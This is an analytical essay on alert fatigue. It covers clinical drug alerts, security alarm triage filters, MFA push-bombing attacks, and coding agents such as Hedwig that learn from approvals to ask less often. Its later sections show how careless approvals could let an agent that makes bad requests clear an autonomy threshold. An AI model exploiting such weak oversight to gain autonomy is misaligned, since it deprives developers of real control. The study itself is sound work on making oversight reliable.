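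Bedside monitors are a more extreme case. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, between 86% and 99.5% of their alarms are false, and nurses in intensive care face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. At the top of both ranges, two of a patient's 400 daily alarms would be real. Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off, and the US Food and Drug Administration has attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

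### The trouble with measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often use the override rate as a stand-in for alert fatigue, though it counts both appropriate overrides and inappropriate ones. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

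Inattention and misjudgement call for different remedies. Ray and colleagues argue that a fatigued clinician would override all types of alert at similar rates. In one large outpatient study, summarised in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts and 85% of alerts suggesting a different drug from the hospital's approved list. Yet only 12% of the interaction overrides were appropriate, compared with 57% of the approved-list overrides. These clinicians were distinguishing between types of alert, but they seem to have underestimated interactions. Showing more clearly how severe an interaction is might help them more than reducing the number of alerts.

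Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. This would separate fatigue from a reasonable habit of ignoring bad alerts. But experts would have to judge which responses are appropriate, which is slow and expensive. The measure would also miss people who respond badly from the start, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

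Asking clinicians has its own problems. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and concluded that fatigue is a continuum. At one end, a doctor doesn't notice the alert at all. Others recognise it from its title or colour and dismiss it without reading the rest. One described the process as "so mindless", yet many who worked this way did not feel fatigued, because a quick dismissal takes little effort. Some doctors felt worn out by alerts because they were trying to understand them. A questionnaire about feeling tired could therefore rate a doctor who tries to understand alerts as more fatigued than one who dismisses them automatically.

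The interviews also support desensitisation more than Ancker's data do. Some doctors said they became attentive again after making a mistake or changing roles, but that the old pattern was likely to return as time passed without another problem. Response times are not a reliable way to detect inattention either, since some doctors said an alert they dismissed quickly had still prompted a useful thought.

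### A filter that learns whom to stop warning

If most alerts are useless, an obvious solution is to predict which ones physicians will reject and stop showing them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built a model to do this at a university teaching hospital in Taiwan. They started with 9,213 prescriptions that had triggered alerts over ten months, and kept 6,453 after removing repeats for the same patient, diagnosis and drug. The model was trained to predict whether the physician accepted or rejected each alert, using inputs that included the diagnosis, the drug, the hospital department and the physician's identity.

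The best version, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.94 on prescriptions held back for testing. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen accepted alert higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For alerts that the model predicts a physician will reject, the researchers propose showing either nothing or a passive alert that doesn't interrupt. The physician would still receive a weekly email listing all the alerts.

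The 0.94 measures agreement with what physicians clicked. No expert judged whether the clicks were right, so the figure doesn't show whether the hidden alerts were safe to hide. A model can also predict clicks very well from the physician's identity, without any medical information. Suppose half of a hospital's alerts go to physicians who accept 90% of them regardless of content, and the other half go to physicians who accept 10%. A model given only the physician's identity would have an AUROC of 0.90. It is unclear how much of the reported 0.94 comes from differences between physicians, but the data included 227 physicians, with an average of 28 alerts each, and the random split probably put most physicians in both the training and test sets.

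In an invented example, a physician receives 100 alerts and overrides them all, although 7 are appropriate, about the same share as in Seoul. A model that always predicts an override is always correct, and the filter then hides all 7 appropriate alerts. A perfect safety filter would show those 7 and hide the other 93, but it would be only 93% accurate at predicting the physician's clicks. Training a model to predict overrides accurately therefore favours the filter that removes all protection from the physician who may need it most. The same dangerous prescription would still trigger a warning if a different doctor wrote it.

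The filter also blocks the evidence that could correct it, because a physician can't accept a warning that the system no longer shows. Even if the physician becomes more careful, the system has no new responses to that warning to learn from. Someone might still notice a mistake from the weekly email, but by then the patient may have been taking the drug for days.

Poly and colleagues recognise that individual habits affect acceptance, and they treat this as a reason to personalise alerts. This has some merit, since a kidney specialist may have good reasons to dismiss dose warnings that a new doctor should read, and a warning that someone always ignores protects no one. Physicians at this hospital also accepted many more alerts than those in most studies, including 52.6% in neurology, the department with the most alerts. But the model cannot distinguish a specialist's justified overrides from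 another physician's careless ones, since both appear in the data as rejections.

In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians. The nurse practitioners may have followed guidelines more closely, or they may have deferred to the software because they had less training in pharmacology. A filter trained on clicks would learn the difference in acceptance but not the reason for it.

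Larger datasets don't solve this. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Liu and colleagues tested on about 3.5 million alerts from a US medical centre. They set it to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users accepted, and the best version could still remove 54% of all alerts. But the 99% target doesn't cover appropriate alerts that users overrode. If users override half of the appropriate alerts, as the physicians in Seoul did, a filter could remove that entire half and still meet the target.

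*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers software that recommends treatments, where accepting a recommendation is equivalent to approving an agent's action. It calls acceptance "nearly uninformative" when it comes from a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Rejections can mislead too. If 35 of 50 clinicians reject a heart drug because they have never started a patient on it, a simple model would treat the drug as a bad choice and stop recommending it. The system would then lose evidence about the drug, as it does when an alert is hidden. The override rate would be low and the model would appear to be working well, while some patients went without a treatment they needed.

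Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to clinicians whom a second model rates as capable. The rating depends on how well the first model predicts the clinician's decisions. This is somewhat circular, because someone who accepts everything could be rated very capable if the first model already favours its own recommendations. Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and add a check against patient outcomes, but they acknowledge that outcome data won't exist when a system is new. They also suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model has ranked low, and monitoring what it has stopped showing. They present a framework without test results, so it is not yet known how well these safeguards work.

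### Training on something other than the click

Of the ten studies that Graafsma and colleagues found up to May 2023, two predicted how users would respond to alerts, and six predicted prescribing errors or orders that needed an intervention. Hospitals had put only two of the ten systems into practice, and nobody had tested any of them at an outside hospital.

Recent papers still differ on what to predict. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) looks for criteria to remove alerts that clinicians are very unlikely to accept, so it still focuses on predicting whether they will click "accept". But these criteria are easier to check than a prediction about one physician. For example, a committee can review a criterion that stops suggestions of cholesterol screening for hospice patients and decide whether it makes medical sense before anyone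 applies it.

Acceptance also remains a common measure of success. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that physicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts from MedGuard, a machine-learning system that flagged 2.28% of about 439,000 prescriptions. This acceptance rate is high compared with most rule-based systems. But some accepted alerts led the physician to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged. An accepted alert may therefore have improved documentation without preventing harm.

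*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blood thinners that is the clearest example of expert-judged labels. At the South Korean hospital where the researchers developed it, a pharmacist reviews every medication order and records any intervention. The researchers trained a model on 75,200 orders to predict which would need an intervention for reasons such as a wrong dose or a duplicate drug. They combined the model with more than a thousand fixed rules, and any order that broke a rule got the highest risk score whatever the model predicted. A prescriber who ignores every warning therefore can't teach the system that the warnings are unnecessary.

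They then tested it at the original hospital and two others, where at least two pharmacists independently reviewed every blood-thinner prescription in the test periods, including those with no alert, which made it possible to count misses. The pharmacists found 120 prescriptions that needed an intervention, and the system had flagged all of them. With only 120 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The AUROC was between 0.871 and 0.963, similar to the 0.94 from Taiwan, but here it measures agreement with pharmacists checking the prescription rather than with the physician who wrote it.

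Pharmacists' verdicts are also imperfect labels. Routine review at the first hospital found problems in 1.1% of orders in 2020, while the double review in 2024 found them in 2.6%. Prescribing may have changed, but routine reviewers probably also missed some errors, and the model learned from their omissions. The system also produced many alerts that needed no action. At one of the outside hospitals, it flagged about a third of prescriptions, and only 82 of the 310 alerts required an intervention.

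A patient's history can sometimes supply a label that doesn't depend on a reviewer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records of drugs patients have taken without a reaction to find allergy alerts that may be unnecessary. It warns that relying on responses to alerts "may perpetuate suboptimal clinical decisions". This approach works for allergies because a tolerated dose is direct evidence about the patient. It would be harder to apply to a rare interaction, because one uneventful prescription is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

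Expert review of the alerts a system issues doesn't reveal the useful ones it failed to issue. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a machine-learning system called MedAware issued almost 100 times fewer alerts than the existing rule-based system, and a far larger share were relevant, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026). Graafsma and colleagues' review reports 0.4 alerts per 100 prescriptions for MedAware, 85% of them relevant, and 37.1 per 100 for the old system, 16% of them relevant. That is 3 to 4 relevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions from MedAware and about 59 from the old system. The difference doesn't mean the hospital lost 55 useful warnings, because it used MedAware in addition to the old system and the two looked for partly different problems. But it shows why a high share of relevant alerts would not be enough to justify replacing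 one system with the other.

### Does removing alerts make people respond better?

Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which a children's hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen without pharmacists reading alerts any more carefully. For example, if they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

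A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drug combinations, since removing an alert doesn't by itself change how many they receive. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the design of a trial in which intensive care units switched, at staggered times, to showing physicians only the interaction alerts that were highly relevant to intensive care. According to the summary in *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the number of high-risk combinations they received fell by 12 to 14%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations appropriately, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

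This is good evidence that showing fewer alerts can improve decisions about the ones that remain. But the effect is modest, and most high-risk combinations still went ahead. Some of those were probably justified, because a critically ill patient may need two drugs that interact. The trial selected alerts by clinical relevance, so it doesn't support removing whichever ones a physician tends to dismiss.

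Other changes to alerts have had less success. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed alternatives such as ranking alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override. Only dividing alerts between prescribers and pharmacists according to their roles appeared to increase acceptance by prescribers. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of drug interaction alerts on patient outcomes as unproven, and a search of studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 found only eight that compared care with and without them.

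## Security alarms and login approvals

Many organisations rely on a *security operations centre*, a team of analysts who watch for attacks on computer systems. Software compares network activity with rules that describe known attacks, and raises an alarm when something matches. An analyst then decides whether the alarm needs action. If it does, the analyst escalates it, for example by opening an investigation or notifying the customer whose network it is. If not, the analyst closes the alarm and takes the next one. The centre's software stores the verdict either way.

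Closing an alarm lets the suspicious activity continue, so it works like an approval, and escalating one works like a refusal. Analysts are more like developers than physicians because they judge activity that someone else started. But some of that activity comes from attackers, who try to make it look ordinary.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent found that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200.

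Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false positive. Some analysts reserve the term *false alarm* for an alarm with no security-related event behind it. One analyst's customer sold tables that drop down, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. A *benign trigger* is an alarm that is correct but harmless. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java goes off constantly at companies that have decided to keep running them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most alarms analysts call false positives are benign triggers.

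Analysts close both false alarms and benign triggers as harmless, which matters for any system that learns from their verdicts. If the alarm was false, the rule is probably badly written and will be wrong elsewhere too. The verdict on a benign trigger depends on facts that may not appear in the alarm. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company, then found out that the customer had recently bought that company. The same flow could have been theft at a different customer, or at this one a year earlier. If the record contains only the word "benign", software may apply the verdict where the reason for it doesn't hold.

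Analysts also face pressures that have little to do with whether an alarm is real. Some centres judge them by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Those who work for outside customers worry about fines or looking incompetent, so they escalate doubtful alarms. The first pressure lowers both the catch rate and the false-refusal rate, and the second raises both.

The feedback is also lopsided. A manager described going through old tickets with customers, who point out the ones they didn't really need to see. Customers can't point out alarms that an analyst wrongly closed, because they never heard about them. A centre therefore learns a lot about its unnecessary escalations, but learns about a wrongly closed alarm only if the attack comes to light some other way.

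Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, mostly at security companies in Europe, so their study is much better evidence of how analysts reason than of how often alarms are false.

### Accuracy when most alarms are false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects people's judgement. Participants classified simulated alarms as true or false. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alarms called true that really were true) was 47% lower. Sensitivity (the share of true alarms that participants called true) did not differ significantly between the groups.

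The drop in precision could have happened without any change in these participants' judgement, because more false alarms gave them more chances to mistake one for a true alarm. Suppose a person always recognises 80% of true alarms and mistakes 17% of false ones for true. Precision would be 82% when half the alarms are true, but only 43% when 14% are, which is also 47% lower. The slower work is better evidence that false alarms hinder analysts, since it means they check fewer alarms in the same shift.

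The experiment doesn't rule out that a flood of false alarms lowers the catch rate. Finding no effect in a short simulation is little evidence about someone who has been closing alarms for months, and even 86% is well below the 99% that the lead analyst described. The coding testers in Anthropic's experiment were closer to that situation, because they met one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

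Surveys by security vendors add little. Intezer's *False Positive Madness* reports that nearly half of alerts are false positives, but describes many of these as legitimate actions that security tools flagged, which mixes false alarms with benign triggers. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of respondents reported encountering false positives frequently or very frequently. Both companies sell products meant to reduce false positives. More importantly, respondents report impressions. An analyst who wrongly closes a real alarm will remember it as a false positive, so the analyst's mistake would appear in a survey as a fault in the software.

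### An alarm that waited 58 hours

Official breach investigations can at least establish what happened to a particular alarm. One of the most detailed accounts is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million.

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached a Capita employee's computer. By 08:00, the company's security software had raised an alarm with the second-highest of four priority levels. The alarm identified the machine and described the threat in plain English, including the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alarms within an hour. At 12:21, the attacker logged in with an administrator's account. Capita's security centre isolated the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alarm, but by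 then the attacker had access to other parts of the network. Over the following week, the attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data, including records on about 6.66 million people, and then locked Capita's systems with ransomware.

The ICO found that Capita had met its one-hour response target for only 19% to 29% of high-priority alarms in each month since November 2022. Capita said its security centre had been handling far more alarms than usual. High-priority alarms had doubled from their previous average, but the ICO found that Capita had done worse in December and January, when there were fewer alarms. There was often only one analyst on shift. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack.

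The centre had more alarms than one person could answer, so clearer wording or a more conscientious analyst might not have helped much. The 58-hour delay also left software without a verdict to learn from during that time. Having no verdict is safer than having a wrong one, provided the software doesn't treat unanswered alarms as harmless.

At the American retailer Target in 2013, people did look at the alarms. Target's detection system raised urgent alerts each time thieves installed or updated software to move stolen payment card data out of the company's network. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore escalated an alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers. Target's chief financial officer later told a Senate committee that some of the intruders' activity had been "evaluated by our security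 officials", as reported in the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*.

It is less certain why Target's staff did nothing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) notes that one alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and suggests that staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system went off often. This is a guess by committee staff who worked mainly from press reports and published analyses. Target had also not allowed the system to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because centres that see many false alarms don't trust software to act on its own. If both explanations apply to Target, false alarms made its staff doubt the alert and also left the company relying on them to act on it.

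### Filters trained on analysts' verdicts

Centres that get more alarms than they can read have good reason to let software close some of them. A filter that misses a few attacks may still be much better than a queue in which most of the serious alarms wait past their deadline. The difficulty is how the filter learns which alarms are safe to close.

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a filter that learns from the decisions of analysts at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. AACT sorts alerts into categories according to the behaviour they report, such as an unfamiliar sign-in. For each category, it calculates how often analysts have recently thought an alert worth investigating:

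$$r = \frac{\text{alerts investigated}}{\text{alerts investigated} + \text{alerts closed}}$$

AACT calculates these rates over the past day, week and month, for the customer concerned and for all customers together. It also calculates one for each user account, machine or other entity that an alert names. A trained model combines the rates with other information, including how long ago the customer last had an alert of this type, and predicts whether an analyst would investigate. AACT can close an alert with a low enough score before any analyst sees it. Each new verdict updates the rates almost immediately.

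The training data contained about 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had investigated about 13%. Those alerts generally received their final label after a review, which could correct a false alarm, and the customer was told about the investigation. Alerts that analysts didn't put into an investigation were labeled "benign" at once, with no second check, so an attack that an analyst had closed would stay in the data as a harmless event.

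In six months of live use, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, which is impressive if the verdicts are right. But AACT, like the medication filter in Taiwan, learns to predict people's decisions, so the low rate may partly reflect AACT closing alerts about real attacks that people would also have closed.

### How a hasty verdict hides the next attack

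Suppose a company gets 40 unfamiliar sign-in alerts in a month, two of them for real attacks, and a filter closes any category of alert that analysts investigate less than 4% of the time. A careful analyst investigates the two attacks and closes the rest, which is a rate of 5%, so the filter keeps showing these alerts. A hurried analyst investigates one attack and closes the other along with the 38 harmless alerts. The rate is then 2.5%, and the filter closes every unfamiliar sign-in alert the next month, including any for real attacks.

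The rate is then unlikely to recover. If the filter's own closures count as verdicts, the next month adds 40 closures and no investigations, and the rate falls to zero. If they don't count, the old verdicts eventually drop out of the one-month window and the rate's denominator becomes zero. AACT then sets the rate to zero, the same value as for a category that analysts have always closed. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled.

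AACT is less fragile than this example because it doesn't depend on a single rate. The record from other customers and the information about how rare an alert is could each keep the score up. Of the 4,002 categories in the data, 2,246 account for 99.8% of the alerts. But the other 1,756 average between one and two alerts each, so one analyst's verdict may be the whole record for a category.

The rates for accounts and machines create a more immediate risk. If an analyst recognises that someone has stolen an employee's password, later alerts about the same account rise in priority within moments, which is a strength of the design. But if the analyst closes that first alert in a hurry, the closure lowers the priority of later ones just as the attacker is starting to use the account.

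Alahmadi and colleagues recommend feeding analysts' verdicts back into detection models, partly so that the models can learn which correct alarms don't matter to a particular organisation. They also warn that a system built on analysts' experience can take on their biases. Storing the reason for each closure would help with benign triggers, since a verdict based on a company merger could then expire or apply only to that customer. It would help less with careless closures, because a person in a hurry can pick a reason as quickly as a verdict. Having another analyst review a random sample of closed alarms would be more useful, and so would planting alarms whose correct verdict the centre already knows.

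### Filters that depend less on one analyst's click

*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks at the command that started the program behind each alert. The researchers grouped the commands from about 102 million alerts into 16,299 clusters of near-identical text, without using any verdicts. They assumed that a command that constantly sets off alerts across many organisations is usually routine. Carbon Filter treats a new alert as false if its command belongs to a cluster and 28 other security features, such as the program's reputation, also look normal for that cluster. A model scores alerts that fit no cluster based on how rare they are.

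Carbon Filter still depends on people's verdicts in two ways. The researchers used labelled alerts to set the weights in the scoring model. They also expect common attacks to form their own clusters eventually, and rely on customers and expert analysts to notice. Once someone finds a malicious alert in a cluster, Carbon Filter stops treating membership of that cluster as a sign of safety. If the reviewer dismisses the alert instead, others like it stay hidden.

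Oliver and colleagues tested the system on two sets of labelled alerts. The first came from the team that writes the detection rules. Several analysts reviewed each alert in this set, and the researchers discarded any that the analysts disagreed about. The second set came from analysts triaging alerts for customers, and the researchers describe no second review.

| System and test data | Who checked the labels | False or harmless alerts removed | Malicious alerts removed |
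|---|---|---|---|
| AACT, live use | Nobody, if the analyst closed the alert | 61% of all alerts | 1.36% (reported false negative rate) |
| Carbon Filter, rule-writing team | Several analysts per alert | 82.5% | 0% |
| Carbon Filter, customer triage | No second check described | 84% | 5.7% |

The test is too small to show that Carbon Filter misses nothing when the labels are good. The 0% figure comes from 32 malicious alerts, which the researchers duplicated to 108 to resemble the mix in real traffic. A filter that missed 5.7% of attacks would have about a 15% chance of catching all 32. Discarding the disputed alerts probably made the test easier too. In the customer data, some of the supposed misses may be harmless alerts that a busy analyst labelled malicious.

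The paper's introduction says that Carbon Filter misclassifies 0.1% or less of malicious alerts, which doesn't fit the 5.7%. It does fit the share of removed alerts that were malicious, which was 0.08% in the customer data (58 of 68,381). That share is tiny mostly because attacks are rare. An analyst can use it to judge how safe it is to ignore the removed alerts, but an organisation under attack needs to know the chance that the filter hides the attack, which is about one in 18 by these labels.

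Other filters involve a similar trade-off. *That Escalated Quickly* (Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues, 2023) describes a Sophos system that predicts whether an alert is "actionable". It suppresses 54% of false positives with a detection rate of 95.1%, so it would miss about one actionable alert in 20. How many real attacks it would miss depends on whether those attacks were labelled actionable.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that ranks incidents rather than closing them. It comes with a public set of priority labels, defined with help from experts, for 9,980 incidents. On average, 92.8% of the incidents it placed in an organisation's top ten belonged among the priorities. After launch, analysts opened alert details 17.5% more often than with a list sorted by severity, which shows that the ranking changed what they looked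 at, but not that they caught more attacks. Ranking is safer than closing because analysts can still find a low-ranked incident, although in a centre as short-staffed as Capita's they may not get that far down the list.

### Login prompts that people approve by reflex

Ordinary employees also make security decisions, often by approving logins on their phones. Many organisations use *multifactor authentication*, which requires something in addition to a password. In one common version, the employee types a password and then presses "approve" on a prompt sent to their phone.

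An attacker who has stolen an employee's password can trigger the same prompt. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes attackers who send hundreds of prompts in a short time, a technique known as *MFA fatigue* or *push bombing*. The employee may eventually approve one by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because they assume one must be legitimate.

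An attacker needs only one approval to gain access, so repeated prompts make even a very high refusal rate inadequate. Suppose an employee refuses 99% of an attacker's prompts, and each decision is independent. The chance of at least one approval after $n$ prompts is $1 - 0.99^{n}$, which is 63% after 100 prompts and 95% after 300. Annoyance would probably raise the chance further.

*Number matching* requires the employee to type a number from the login screen into the phone app before a login is approved. If an attacker in another city started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the employee can't see it. Each prompt has a new number, so sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker much. CISA recommends number matching for organisations that can't yet adopt stronger methods. CISA gives no figures for how many break-ins it prevents, so the case for it rests on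 how it works.

Number matching is a convincing defense against push bombing because employees can't approve a login by reflex. But a correct number shows only that the person holding the phone could see the login screen or got the number from someone who could, not that they checked what they were logging in to. An attacker can build a fake login page, pass the stolen password to the real site, and display the real site's number on the fake page. An employee who carefully copies that number into their phone still lets the attacker in. This is why CISA prefers the FIDO standard, which blocks a login attempt on a fake site even if the employee doesn't spot the fake.

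Number matching helps with login prompts because the user only has to confirm that they are trying to log in right now, and being able to see the login screen is strong evidence that they are. It would be less useful for a coding agent's requests. If an agent displayed a number beside `cargo build` and asked the developer to type it, the developer would see the number whether the project was safe or contained malware. Typing it would show that they were at the computer and had paused for a second or two, but not that they had read the command.

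An approval prompt normally appears only after someone has entered the correct password, so a denied prompt may mean the password has been stolen. CISA therefore recommends that employees report denied prompts and that security staff investigate them. A login system that kept only successful logins would lose its best warning of an attack, and would record a mistaken approval as an ordinary login by the account's owner.

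## Agents that gain autonomy from past approvals

Some agents keep a record of approvals and use it to decide which later actions need a person's permission. One example is Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built as a research prototype, which becomes less likely to ask about a file after five approvals. Their description is detailed enough to trace how an approval affects the next prompt.

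Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven wanted agents to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear only about risky or unexpected actions. Shukla and colleagues argue that fixed settings suit such people badly, because developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while, and the same developer may want to approve every change to one file and ignore changes to another. An agent that learned these preferences could stop asking about routine edits and leave the developer more attention for important ones, such as changes to security code or to an interface that other programs rely on.

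### From a click to a score

Before Hedwig takes an action or consults anything it has learned from approvals, it checks the developer's *hard constraints*, such as a rule never to write to a folder of production settings. Ordinary code enforces these constraints, so the language model can't reinterpret them.

If no constraint settles the matter, a *logistic regression* scores the action. This is a simple statistical model that multiplies each of several features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Hedwig uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, whether earlier changes failed their tests, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The score determines what happens next:

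| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Runs the action silently and lists it in the end-of-session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Runs the action and flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

After each approval or denial, Hedwig adjusts the weights by stochastic gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after every example. In its standard form, the correction is

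$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the action's features, $p$ the score and $\eta$ the step size. The verdict $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. Hedwig saves the weights for each repository, so today's clicks affect later sessions.

The correction is larger when the verdict is more surprising. If an action scores 0.15 and the developer denies it, the weights move by 0.15 units. If the developer approves it, they move by 0.85 units in the other direction. Below 0.20, where a low score makes Hedwig ask, an approval therefore always moves the weights more than four times as far as a denial would. This is reasonable if the developer thought about the request, because agreeing to something unexpected reveals a lot about what they want. But a reflexive approval is just as surprising to the model and gets the same large correction. (Hedwig also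 asks at some fixed points, such as before carrying out a plan that changes several files, and the imbalance may be smaller there.)

Hedwig might be able to distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. Shukla and colleagues say it records "how carefully the developer reviews changes", and a report from their demonstration lists "7 deliberate approvals". But they don't define a deliberate approval or explain whether a careless one has less effect on the weights. If the label depends on how long the developer took to answer, a careless approval given after a coffee break could be labeled deliberate.

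Hedwig also uses the developer's overall approval rate. At 90% or more, it infers that the developer wants fewer check-ins and skips the review of low-risk plans. Plans that touch security-sensitive paths or files with a poor record still need approval. A developer can also revoke trust for one topic, such as changes to the programming interface, and Hedwig will then require approval for every such change, regardless of past approvals. This safeguard is valuable, but developers will use it only if they realise there is a problem.

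### A test with invented developers

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They had no history from real users, so they invented two developers. The cautious one denied every change to interfaces, data models and configuration, and approved all tests and documentation. The permissive one approved 19 of 20 changes. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 synthetic decisions from each developer and compared it with Claude Code, which received each developer's preferences as written instructions. Another language model judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review.

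| Invented developer | Check-ins the judge expected | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig caught all four operations and asked about two others. Claude Code missed two changes despite explicit instructions to ask about them. This supports enforcing limits in ordinary code, since a model may overlook a written preference. However, the comparison excludes Claude Code's standard permission prompts because they appear regardless of the instructions.

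The evidence that Hedwig learned anything useful is weak. The two histories led to a difference of two check-ins in a single run, and some of that difference may come from the 90% rule, which only the permissive history triggered. Shukla and colleagues call the test illustrative and plan a study with real users.

Synthetic histories also leave out rubber-stamping. The permissive developer approved 95% of changes because the researchers had defined that as the developer's preference. In a real log, the same approval rate could come from someone who had stopped reading the changes. The judge also used the developers' preferences, so it counted all four of the permissive developer's check-ins as unnecessary without considering whether any of the changes were risky. The test can show that Hedwig adapts to a consistent preference, but not what it does when approvals don't reflect a preference.

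### An easy threshold to pass

A simple calculation shows how empty approvals could affect a rule like Hedwig's. It is an illustration and not a finding about Hedwig, which also looks at the risk of each plan. Suppose a system grants an agent more freedom once its approval rate reaches 90%, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-refusal rate of 3%, the figures from Anthropic's testers and users. If a share $b$ of the agent's requests is bad, the approval rate is

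$$0.864\,b + 0.97\,(1-b) = 0.97 - 0.106\,b.$$

The table compares this reviewer with the attentive one from the earlier example, who catches 80% of bad requests and refuses 5% of good ones. It also includes a tired reviewer who catches 5% of bad requests and refuses 3% of good ones.

| Share of the agent's requests that are bad | Approval rate, attentive reviewer | Approval rate, reviewer at the testers' average | Approval rate, tired reviewer |
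|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 91.7% | 96.0% |

The threshold works fairly well with the attentive reviewer, since an agent fails once about 7% of its requests are bad. With the testers' average, an agent passes even if half its requests are bad, and the approval rate falls below 90% only when about two-thirds are. The tired reviewer would approve 95% of requests even if all were bad.

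The 50% row is extreme, because a developer would soon notice so much damage and start reading the prompts. The 10% row is more worrying because the agent makes a bad request several times a day, yet its approval rate is only one percentage point below that of a perfect agent. Separating that difference reliably from chance would take more than a thousand prompts. Even then, the system couldn't distinguish the flawed agent from a perfect one whose user rejects 4% of good requests as a matter of taste.

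Raising the threshold wouldn't help much. A threshold of 96% would exclude the agent with 10% bad requests, but also a perfect agent with the attentive reviewer. The rule would then favour agents with careless reviewers.

A model that predicts approvals has the same problem. If it kept learning from this reviewer's verdicts on a kind of request that was bad half the time, its score would settle near 0.92, the share the reviewer approves, which is high enough for Hedwig to act silently.

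### Twenty approvals from the same person

Weak approvals would add up if they were independent. At the testers' average, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so 20 independent approvals of the same kind of action would multiply the odds that this kind of action is bad by $0.89^{20}$, or about 0.1. Fifty would multiply them by about 0.003, and the system could become very confident even if the reviewer had never looked closely.

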